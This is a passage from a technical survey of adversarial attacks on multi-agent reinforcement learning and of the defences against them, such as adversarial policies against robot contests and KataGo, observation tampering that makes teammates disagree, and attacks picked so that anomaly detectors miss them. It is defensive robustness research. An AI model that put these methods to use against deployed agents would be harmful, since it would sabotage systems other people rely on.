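Most of the damage comes from losing one useful unit out of five. Even random actions left the team with almost no wins, so an attack that takes account of the whole team could do little more damage. The victim's own values, which a single-agent attack would use, were also slightly better guides than QMIX's estimate of the team's value.

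Choosing a harmful action for the victim is easier than altering its observations so that it takes that action. When the attacker could change each input by only a small fixed amount, steering the victim towards its own lowest-valued action left the team with 2% of its wins. Steering it towards the actions recommended by the trained policy left 83%, because those actions were harder to induce. With larger alterations, both approaches cut the win rate to 1% or less. The team-specific objective was therefore effective only when the attacker could make larger alterations.

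The fast gradient sign method, the simplest single-agent attack, was less effective. It shifts every input slightly in the direction that makes the agent's usual choice less likely, without aiming for any particular alternative. Under this attack, the team still won 28.7% of its games, far more than when the victim acted at random.

More recent single-agent attacks may need little adaptation. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack developed for Atari games and simulated robots. It uses earlier alterations to plan the next one and favours those it expects to reduce future reward most. On the same StarCraft map, again against a QMIX team with a single victim, it reduced the team's reward more than a method made for teams. This result comes from only one map, where even random actions were almost enough to defeat the team.

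### Choosing the victim and the moment

The damage from attacking one agent depends on how the team earns its reward. In the all-or-nothing game, the team earns 1 only if every agent chooses 1, so changing any agent's action removes the whole reward. In the headcount game, the team earns 1 for each agent that chooses 1, so changing one agent's action in a team of ten removes only a tenth of the reward. An attacker with a limited budget therefore has to decide which agents to disturb and when.

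This choice can matter even if the victims don't affect one another. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated how two attackers should divide a limited budget between two victims, each moving among three locations. When the budget was renewed at every step, the best division left the victims with about 28% of their normal reward, against about 54% for a random division. The example is tiny, and the attackers knew the victims' policies.

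In a team, the best agent to attack can change from one step to the next. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, trained an attacker to choose one victim at each step and the action to make that victim take. The attacker couldn't see inside the victims' networks, so it trained substitute networks to imitate the victims and used them to work out how to alter the chosen victim's observations.

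They compared it with their own version of the attack by Lin and colleagues, which always disturbs the same agent, and with random noise added to every agent's observations. These are the win rates of QMIX teams on four StarCraft maps:

| Map | No attack | Victim chosen at each step | Same victim throughout | Noise on all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 8m | 100% | 0% | 32% | 6% |
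| bane vs bane | 100% | 22% | 43% | 16% |
| 27m vs 30m | 94% | 28% | 47% | 23% |

Choosing a new victim at each step worked better than always disturbing the same one. But the two attacks also differ in how they alter observations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of switching victims.

The random noise results in the last column are important counter-evidence. Random noise uses no model of the team, yet it came close to the adaptive attack on the smaller maps and beat it on the two with the largest teams. It did this by disturbing every agent, with alterations about two to three times as large. It was also much easier to detect. On the two largest maps, a detector of abnormal behaviour scored about 0.9 out of 1 against the noise and less than 0.4 against the adaptive attack. Choosing victims carefully is therefore most useful to an attacker who needs to avoid detection.

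Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but their attacker fully controls the victims' actions while it trains. Few outsiders would have that much access to a working system.

An attacker who alters messages between agents can likewise choose whom to deceive and when, and also which message to alter. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), Standen, Kim and Szabo measure how strongly each agent's output responds to small changes in each message it receives. Their attack alters the messages with the strongest effect, targets the agent most sensitive to them, and acts only when that sensitivity passes a threshold. The attack requires full knowledge of the victim's network.

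The attack was tested in 30 scenarios, including navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. It had the greatest impact in half of them, where it improved on the other attacks by an average of 42%. In the rest, at least one alternative did as well or better. The alternatives included rules for timing attacks developed for single agents. The clearest benefit came from how the attack chose messages, which worked at least as well as random choice against every system.

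Some of the attacked teams scored higher than they did without an attack. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that they had overestimated how well the teams were trained. It also shows the risk of relying on an agent's own value estimates, since the action the agent rates worst may improve the team's score.

### Making agents disagree

Some attacks make sense only against several agents. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes attacks meant to make teammates see the world differently from one another. For instance, if two agents have to intercept a target together, the attacker can make it appear in a different place to each of them.

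The main attack uses only the agents' observations. The attacker trains a network to predict what each agent sees from what the others see, then looks for small changes to the observations that make these predictions as wrong as possible. In another version, the attacker cannot read the observations and instead adds a fixed pattern to each agent's input, chosen to push the agents in unrelated directions.

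Andam and colleagues tested these attacks on 22 tasks that involved collecting food, moving shelves in a warehouse or fighting StarCraft battles. One baseline was a single-agent attack applied to each agent separately. It imitates each agent's policy, then makes that agent's preferred action less likely. To do this, the attacker needs to see the agents' actions as well as their observations.

In six of the ten food-collecting tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat this imitation attack. In the StarCraft tasks, the prediction-based attack often did better. The fixed patterns were less reliable there, and in several battles they were hardly more effective than random noise.

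The results also show that the single-agent approach still works. Applied separately to each agent with full access to its network, it remained a strong baseline, and the prediction-based attack came close to it on two StarCraft maps. Causing disagreement is therefore mainly a way to attack with less information. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations could be enough to train the prediction network.

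The same network can help choose victims. It best predicts the observations of agents whose information overlaps most with the rest of the team's. When Andam and colleagues applied the fixed patterns to these agents instead of to randomly chosen ones, the team's reward fell by a further 6 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the type of task.

Most of these tests used MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO with a centralised critic. In the StarCraft tasks, larger disturbances tended to hurt QMIX teams more than MAPPO teams, but in the food-collecting task the two methods were affected almost equally. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that MAPPO withstood altered observations somewhat better than QMIX. Since the agents' own networks had the same structure, one suggested explanation is the central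 network used in training. Neither method withstood tampering with rewards or actions.

### Which attacks carry over?

| Attack | Result against several agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every agent's observations | Works as it stands, but is easy to detect | Chen and colleagues, eight tasks |
| Making each agent's preferred action less likely | Works as it stands when applied to every agent | Andam and colleagues, 22 tasks |
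| Steering one victim towards its own lowest-valued action | Works as it stands in a small team | Lin and colleagues, one map |
| Learned disturbance of one victim | Works once the objective is the team's reward | Lin and colleagues and He and colleagues, one map |
| Timing rules for disturbing a single agent | Sometimes work as they stand; choosing the victim and message as well helps in half the scenarios | Standen and colleagues, 30 scenarios |
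| Untargeted gradient attack on one victim | Does less damage than random actions | Lin and colleagues, one map |
| Changing only actions, or only rewards within their normal range | Fails for some games and targets | Liu and Lai, proof |
| Poisoning planned as if the partner were fixed | Can misjudge the price in either direction | The matching example above |

The evidence for the learned attacks is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because the studies usually change several things at once, such as the number of victims, the size of the alterations and what the attacker knows. The comparison by Lin and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, since it keeps the victim and the size of each alteration the same, but it covers only one map and one training method.

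None of these comparisons shows whether teams are more fragile than single agents. Lin and colleagues suggest that cooperation makes a team more vulnerable to the failure of one member, but they did not compare a team with a single agent. A direct test would train one agent to control all five StarCraft units and then disturb only the input from one unit. The agent would still receive accurate input from the other four, so it might detect the inconsistency, which a victim that observes only its own surroundings could not do.

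For poisoning, the most useful missing comparison is between attacks on a PPO agent with a frozen partner and attacks on one whose partner is still learning, with the same attacker and target. The matching example suggests that the attack would need less poisoning with a learning partner when the target is an equilibrium, and more when it isn't.

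## How can an attacker win by taking part in the game?

An online poker player usually can't alter an opponent's cards or winnings, but can choose how to play. An attacker who only plays the game needs far less access than the attackers in the last section, who tampered with agents' observations, actions or rewards. An adversarial policy controls another participant in the game and is trained to make a particular victim fail through ordinary moves.

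Littman's football challenger was an early example, since it learned to beat a player whose policy no longer changed.

### Freezing the victim

Like any agent in a Markov game, the attacker faces transition probabilities and rewards averaged over the other player's choices. If the victim has stopped learning, these averages stay fixed, so the game becomes an ordinary MDP and the attacker can use PPO to look for a best response. It doesn't need to know the victim's policy, because every game it plays gives it samples of the resulting transitions and rewards.

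A frozen victim can still act at random, as long as its probabilities stay the same. It can also react to the attacker's earlier moves, as the partner in the matching game did by copying the agent's last action, but then the state has to include whatever the victim remembers.

### Robots that win by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this reduction on contests between simulated robots. Other researchers had already trained the victims by self-play, against old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze these victims and trained attackers with ordinary PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing.

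The settings were also ordinary, with a clipping range of 0.2 and no entropy bonus. In the games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, PPO needed a fairly large entropy bonus to approach an equilibrium. An attacker can do without one because an MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, whereas equilibrium play often has to stay random. (The attacker may still benefit from some randomness while it explores.)

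In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner (the victim) has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of its games, and the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a football penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either.

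In sumo wrestling, a player who falls over loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its bouts while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, fewer than the best normal opponents won. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Each result comes from the best of five attackers, so a single training run would often do worse.

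The result in You Shall Not Pass also gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the normal blocker averages −0.06 against the runner and the adversarial blocker averages 0.72. The normal pair's exploitability is therefore at least ½ × (0.72 + 0.06) = 0.39. The pair was still far from equilibrium after more than a billion steps of self-play, even though their games against each other were almost even.

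### What the victim sees

The attacker might have won by physically blocking the runner. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's observations of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against a victim that sees it | Wins against a masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

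Masking the opponent's position made the victim worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The attack therefore works through the victim's observations, like the tampering in the last section, but the attacker changes them only by moving its own body. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore it, but the victim's network hadn't learned to ignore the position of an opponent lying harmlessly on the floor.

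Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations, or neuron outputs, inside the victim's network. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how likely other activations were, and found that those caused by the adversarial policy were the least likely.

However, unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the victim's failure. An opponent that moved at random caused activations nearly as unlikely as those the attacker caused, yet random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In these games, the attacker had to find particular observations that led the victim to take bad actions. The penalty shoot-out gives weaker evidence of this, because random or motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games there.

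Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of their input. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 of the victim's inputs, compared with 15 for a four-legged robot, and the attack worked much better on humanoids. But the two robots also differ in how they balance and move, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

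### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

Wang and colleagues again froze the victim, but replaced PPO with a training process similar to KataGo's own. The attacker also searches ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It must therefore be able to run the network on any position, but it doesn't need to see the parameters. Training started from a random network, which would have lost every game against the full program, so the attacker first played earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it was winning often enough.

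Their first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. It tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program, with these results against the original one:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
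|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a fast home computer. The attacker's search modelled KataGo as replying without searching, so a rough model of the victim was enough.

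The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later version of this attack still won 56% of games against a KataGo network retrained to resist it.

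The attacker seems to beat KataGo by exploiting a particular flaw rather than by being a stronger Go player. Training the second attacker took only about 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. A's win over B is therefore weak evidence of how A would do against other opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The attacker also did poorly against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it still predicted KataGo's replies. But the flaw is not limited to KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and also beat Leela Zero.

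### Directing the attack at the victim

Plain PPO rewards the attacker for winning but gives it little guidance on how to find a weakness in the victim. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues added a term to PPO's objective that rewards the attacker for changing what the victim does. They train a model to imitate the victim, then use it to estimate how much the victim's next action depends on the attacker's behaviour. The extra reward is larger when the victim's output responds more strongly to the part of its input that describes the attacker.

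A changed action isn't always a worse one, so the objective also keeps PPO's usual advantage term. The method won an average of 60% of games in a robot contest, compared with 50% for the attack by Gleave and colleagues, and 100% compared with 90% in a version of Pong. It reached a 50% win rate in the robot contest after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million, and its results varied less during training. However, the attacker has to know what the victim observes, and it might not in a game with hidden information.

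Another difficulty is that when the game isn't strictly zero-sum, the attacker can earn more without hurting the victim. Suppose it can gather resources, which gives each player a reward of 5, or raid the victim, which gives the attacker 4 and the victim −4. An attacker trained with PPO to maximise its own reward would learn to gather. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead maximises the attacker's value minus the victim's, which makes gathering worth 0 and raiding worth 8. The attacker needs to know the victim's rewards, but can often work them out from the game's score.

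Since the frozen victim's value depends only on what the attacker does, Guo and colleagues can estimate it with a second critic and extend TRPO's improvement bound to the difference between the attacker's value and the victim's. Their practical version applies PPO's clip separately to the attacker's and the victim's advantages. But as printed, the clip on the victim's term works backwards. Suppose an action has an advantage of -2 for the victim and its probability ratio has risen to 1.4. With a clip range of 0.2, PPO would cap the term at 2.4, but the printed formula gives 2.8, so training keeps pushing the ratio up. Applying one clip to the difference between the advantages would avoid this.

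### Imitating the victim during training

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an imitator to predict the victim's next action and give that prediction to the attacker as an extra input. Ordinary imitation learning uses a fixed set of recorded examples, but here the attacker sees the victim only in situations that its own play brings about. The imitator's training data therefore changes as the attacker's policy changes. This is another form of non-stationarity, and it occurs even though the victim is frozen.

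Bui and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error. The bound shrinks with the square root of the KL divergence between the attacker's policy during training and its final policy, so the imitator can stabilise once the attacker does. In their stronger version, the imitator is also trained to keep the attacker's reward low, which prepares the attacker for difficult replies.

They compared the methods in four robot contests, with 1,000 games each. The figures in brackets include draws.

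| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
| Humanoid sumo | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Four-legged sumo | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

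The original attack did much worse here than the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for You Shall Not Pass. One possible reason is that they reported only the best of five attackers.

In four-legged sumo, the newer methods won almost no games but drew about four-fifths of them. Bui and colleagues say that the victim can easily force a draw in this game. The attacker's objective, which subtracts the victim's reward from its own, may also contribute. When both players receive the same reward for a draw, the difference is 0, which is better for the attacker than a loss, so the attacker learns to settle for draws when wins are hard to get.

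Bui and colleagues also hid the victim from the attackers. In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but that of the attack by Gleave and colleagues fell only from 56% to 48%. Together with the masking test, this suggests that the attacker wins mainly by being seen and hardly needs to see its victim. In humanoid sumo, where the attacker has to stay upright, the two older attacks won at most 1% of games when they couldn't see the victim. The attack with the imitator still won 66%, because the imitator still received the full state.

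### Attacking with a limited view

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers that see only part of the state and face a team instead of a single victim. The attackers control several prey trying to escape a team of predators whose policies are fixed. The predators don't learn, but the prey still have to learn together from partial views. This makes the problem a partially observable stochastic game instead of an MDP, so the attackers use multi-agent methods, including the one by Lowe and colleagues.

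The attack trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey might see. Some of these situations are rare. In one setting with three predators, the prey saw all three 65% of the time and none only 4% of the time. The attack therefore shares experience between similar situations and keeps the policy that performs best in each.

With two prey, three predators and a short viewing distance, the predators caught prey in 73% of games against an ordinary frozen-victim attack and in 56% against the full method. They caught prey in 77% of games when the attack split the problem without sharing experience, which made it slightly worse than the ordinary attack.

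These games are a weak test of hidden information. Predators caught prey trained with a full view in 63% of games, and prey that couldn't see them at all in 64%. The prey mostly learned to flee to the edge of the map at full speed, which takes little knowledge of where the predators are. The attack also depended on which victims it faced. Against predators that followed simple hand-written rules, the trained prey were caught slightly more often than prey that also followed simple rules.

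### Attacking from outside the contest

An attacker may not be able to join the victim's game as an opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains neutral bystanders, such as another car on the same road, while the policies of all the other agents stay fixed. The bystander has no contest to win and can't see the victim's rewards, so its reward comes from signs that the victim is failing, such as damage or delay. A network with memory estimates this reward from what the bystander has seen so far.

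The attack reduced victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving tasks. On one map, attacks using the estimated reward reduced the win rate by 80%, compared with 20% for a conventional reward, but on another map both reduced it by 90%.

These results should be interpreted differently from those in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best possible policy can be vulnerable in a task such as driving, where everyone depends on the others' cooperation. A car that blocks the road would delay even the best driver. Without a test such as masking, a fall in the success rate doesn't show whether the bystander confused the victim or obstructed it.

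### When the reduction fails

Against a frozen victim, an attacker can use PPO's loop, clipping and advantage estimates unchanged. The later methods mostly alter the reward or give the attacker more information. What matters is which parts of the problem stay fixed and which ones the attacker can see:

| Situation | What the attacker faces | Does single-agent PPO apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen victims; the attacker sees the state and anything they remember | MDP | Yes, unchanged |
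| Frozen victims with hidden cards or memory | MDP with a partly hidden state | Yes, but the policy needs a memory |
| Frozen victims and several attacking agents with separate views | Partially observable stochastic game | Only as independent learning, without the single-agent guarantee |
| A victim that learns | Markov game | It can run, but the best response keeps moving |
| Several victims that adapt to each other | Markov game | The same, even if they ignore the attacker |

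In the delivery game, suppose robot 1 always takes the corridor and an attacker sends in a third robot to block it. If robot 1's policy is frozen, it never delivers and its return falls from 10 to 0. If robot 1 is still learning, it switches to the detour and earns 3, and the third robot no longer blocks anyone. Bui and colleagues give a simpler example. An attacker trained against a victim that always plays rock learns to always play paper, so it loses every game if the victim switches to scissors.

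Small changes to the victim's policy do less damage to an attack. Bui and colleagues prove that if the victim's policy stays within a KL divergence of ε from the original, the return an attacker can achieve falls by at most a constant times √ε. But the constant is so large that, with γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, and is therefore uninformative, once ε passes about 0.0003. That corresponds to changing a 50% probability by about one percentage point. As with TRPO's bound, attacks may still work after changes much larger than the theorem covers.

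The victim's policy only has to stay the same for as long as the attack takes. Wu and colleagues point out that developers can't retrain a game-playing agent after every match, and Ma and colleagues note that robots may keep the same policy for months between updates. The robot attackers needed only eight hours of training, but also 20 million steps of play against the victim or a copy of it. A service that limits how often anyone can play would make the attack much slower.

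When several victims adapt to each other, the attacker's problem can change even if none of them responds to the attack. Suppose an attacker wins by guessing which action two partners in the matching game will choose. An attacker that guesses A always wins if the partners are frozen on A, but if they are still learning and switch to B together, it always loses until it learns to guess B.

Hidden information matters only if the attacker can't work it out from play. Suppose a victim tosses a coin before each match, then plays rock every round if it lands heads and scissors if it lands tails. This victim is frozen, because its rule never changes. In a long match, an attacker with memory learns the result of the toss from the first round and wins all the others. In a one-round match, its best move is rock, which wins half the time and draws otherwise.

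Ma and colleagues found something similar when victims switched among a fixed set of policies. If the attacker could train against the whole set, switching changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3%. If the attacker had trained against only a third of the set, switching made the attack up to 43% less effective in some settings, but slightly more effective in a few.

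## Why is defence harder when attacker and defender both learn?

An attacker who trains against a frozen victim has a fixed problem to solve, but the defender's problem changes because the attacker can train again each time the victim improves.

Suppose a victim always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and an attacker has learned to play paper. If the defender retrains the victim against this attacker, the victim learns to play scissors and wins every game. But a new attacker can then learn to play rock and win every game, so a worst-case opponent still wins as often as it did before the retraining.

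### Retraining against a known attacker

Gleave and colleagues tested retraining as a defence in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversarial blocker drops to the ground and the runner falls over. They retrained one runner only against this blocker, and another against a random mix of adversarial and normal blockers. In both cases the adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, the first runner no longer played well against a normal blocker. The second did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

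They then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had before the retraining. They also beat the original runner, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses it had all along.

Retraining can fail even if the attackers stay the same. Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft team against three hostile bystanders with fixed policies. The training didn't converge, and it also made the team play much worse when there was no attack. One possible reason is that the team's agents kept changing each other's environment as they learned. Peng and colleagues conclude that existing techniques can hardly defend against their attack, but they tried retraining on only one map.

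### Hardened Go programs

Go should be easier to defend than robot control. KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and even novices can learn to avoid the ring attack once someone explains it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences.

The first defence came from KataGo's developers. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the ring attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

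For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of retraining. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved program. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the network's design.

New attackers beat all three:

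| Defence | New attacker | Positions the program examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
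| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The May program faced a different attacker, so the rise to 56% doesn't mean that the program was weaker.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took only 6% of the computation used to train its victim. All the other attackers in the table used some form of the ring attack. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a human could defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning a defence that works against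 rings in general.

The nine rounds of retraining did make the program harder to attack. The separate attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. It did well when the program searched little, but made almost no progress against deeper search. The last attacker in the series did better against deeper search, but its training used 26% as much computation as the program's.

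Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become robust if it could train against enough different attacks, which would require a way of finding them with less computation.

The vision transformer result shows that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. They did not test this explanation directly.

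### Letting the attacker learn faster

Repeated retraining may never settle on a fixed policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that always plays the best response to the latest attacker goes from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock. If both sides instead take gradient steps of the same size, they can circle the equilibrium, as in the section on competition.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by letting the attacker learn much faster than the defender. The attacker finds its best response to the defender's current policy. The defender then takes one small step against that response, and the attacker starts again.

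Suppose the victim initially plays rock half the time. At each step, the attacker replies to the victim's strategy. The defender then shifts five percentage points of the victim's probability from the move that does worst against that reply to the move that does best.

| Defender's steps | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Attacker's best reply | Attacker's average win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper | 0.25 |
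| 1 | 45% | 25% | 30% | Paper | 0.15 |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 35% | Rock | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 30% | Paper | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35% | 30% | 35% | Rock | 0.05 |

From here on, the victim keeps moving around the equilibrium and the attacker's average win stays at 0.05. Smaller steps would reduce that average further. If the defender had instead fully retrained the victim against the attacker's first reply, paper, the victim would always play scissors and the next attacker would win every game.

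Finding a complete best response at every step is expensive, so the practical version uses two-speed learning, as in the section on competition, with the attacker as the faster player. Since only the victim has to be robust, Liu and colleagues measure one-sided exploitability:

Expl(victim) = − min V(victim, (1 − ε) × normal policy + ε × attack)

V is the victim's return, and the minimum is over all attacks. At each step, the other player follows the attack with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise. The attacker has full control when ε = 1. A smaller ε describes an attacker who meets resistance, for example while trying to hijack a drone.

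They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the damage is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², which shrinks as ε does. But with γ = 0.99, this limit exceeds the highest possible return when ε is above 0.005, so it is rarely informative.

Their main theorem shows that the victim's exploitability, averaged over the training run, comes within any chosen error of the lowest possible value if the steps are small enough and training lasts long enough. To reduce the error by a factor of ten, the defender's steps must shrink by a further factor of 10,000 relative to the attacker's. As in the similar theorem by Daskalakis and colleagues, the final policy may be more exploitable than the average.

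The theorem assumes that the players see the state, store their action probabilities in a table and know their exact gradients. The game's starting states must also adequately cover the states that matter later. Liu and colleagues say that the proof extends to gradients estimated from samples, but it doesn't cover neural networks.

Their experiments go beyond these conditions. In Kuhn poker, where each player's card is hidden, they could search the whole game tree and compute exploitability exactly. Victims trained against exact best responses converged fastest and ended up least exploitable. The two-speed version came close when the attacker learned fast enough, and it did better than training at equal speeds.

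They also used PPO to train both sides in Robosumo, a wrestling game between simulated robots. In the run they show, the victim's score swung up and down when both sides trained at equal speeds, but soon settled with two-speed training. They then trained a new PPO attacker against each finished victim. Attackers scored lower against the two-speed victim than against victims from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play. This is good evidence that the defence helps, but a stronger attacker might still find weaknesses that PPO missed.

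### Searching for an equilibrium directly

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, try to make both players robust at once by finding a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, no attacker can do better against an equilibrium policy than the equilibrium opponent does. Their method works as follows:

1. Create several policies for each player (two in the experiments).
2. For each policy, find the strongest opponent among the other player's current policies.
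3. Hold that opponent fixed and improve the policy against it with PPO.
4. Repeat, then play all the final policies against each other and keep the strongest one for each player.

Guo and colleagues state that this converges to an approximate equilibrium if the learning rate is bounded and the value function is smooth. They argue that each update narrows the gap between the results achieved by the two players' strongest opponents. But they measure the gap against the same opponents before and after the update. Different opponents may be strongest afterwards, so the gap can widen again.

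"Strongest" also means strongest only among the policies in the current set. If all of a player's policies start out identical, every policy trains against the other player's latest policy. The method is then ordinary simultaneous training, which can cycle in matching pennies. The stated conditions don't exclude this case, so the guarantee needs a further condition.

The experimental results are better than this suggests. PATROL reached the known equilibrium in all seven small test games, including matching pennies, while self-play and fictitious play often failed to settle. Guo and colleagues then used PPO and Wu and colleagues' method to train new attackers in Pong, StarCraft II and four robot contests. These attackers generally won less often against PATROL's policies than against policies trained by self-play, except in four-legged sumo, where there was little difference.

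PATROL's policies also did well in normal play. In You Shall Not Pass, they lost 13% and 32% of games against existing opponents, depending on which side they played, while self-play policies lost 28% and 38%. The main drawback was extra computation, since the method trains several policies for each player.

However, a guaranteed minimum can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's two players won only 24% of its games against the other. If this pair is close to equilibrium, no training method could give that player a much better worst-case result.

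The guarantee also holds only for two-player Markov games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Guo and colleagues say it doesn't hold for extensive-form games such as poker, and they leave games with more players to future work.

### When a teammate may be hostile

A teammate may be broken or under an attacker's control, and the other agents have to work out which teammate it is while they play.

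Suppose an agent can work alone and earn 0.6, or work with a partner and earn 1 if the partner does its part. A normal partner does so 90% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. If one partner in ten is faulty, the agent should update its belief like this:

| Partner's failures in a row | Probability that the partner is faulty | Value of working together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.76 |
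| 2 | 74% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.53 |

The agent should start working alone after three failures. An agent trained only with faulty partners would always work alone, which is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of partners are faulty.

This is a simple Bayesian game, meaning a game in which players have private types and form beliefs about each other's types. Simin Li and colleagues used this approach in their 2024 method, EIR-MAPPO. Its agents keep beliefs about which teammates are compromised but train only against a worst-case adversary, according to *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026). They may therefore respond badly to a teammate that is broken or has some other goal.

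Kazari and Dán propose BATPAL, which trains a team against adversaries of different severity. They measure severity against a fixed reference team:

severity = (normal return − return with this adversary) / (normal return − return with the worst adversary)

For example, the StarCraft team that Lin and colleagues attacked averaged a reward of 20 normally, 11.1 when one unit acted at random and 9.4 under the worst attack. Random actions by one unit therefore had a severity of 8.9/10.6 = 0.84.

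BATPAL divides this scale into four levels. At each level, it looks for the adversary that most harms the team currently in training, while keeping the adversary's severity against the reference team within that level. The reference team never changes, so the levels keep their meaning as the other policies change. PPO's clip helps keep the adversaries within their levels. As in two-speed training, the adversaries take steps at least as large as the team's.

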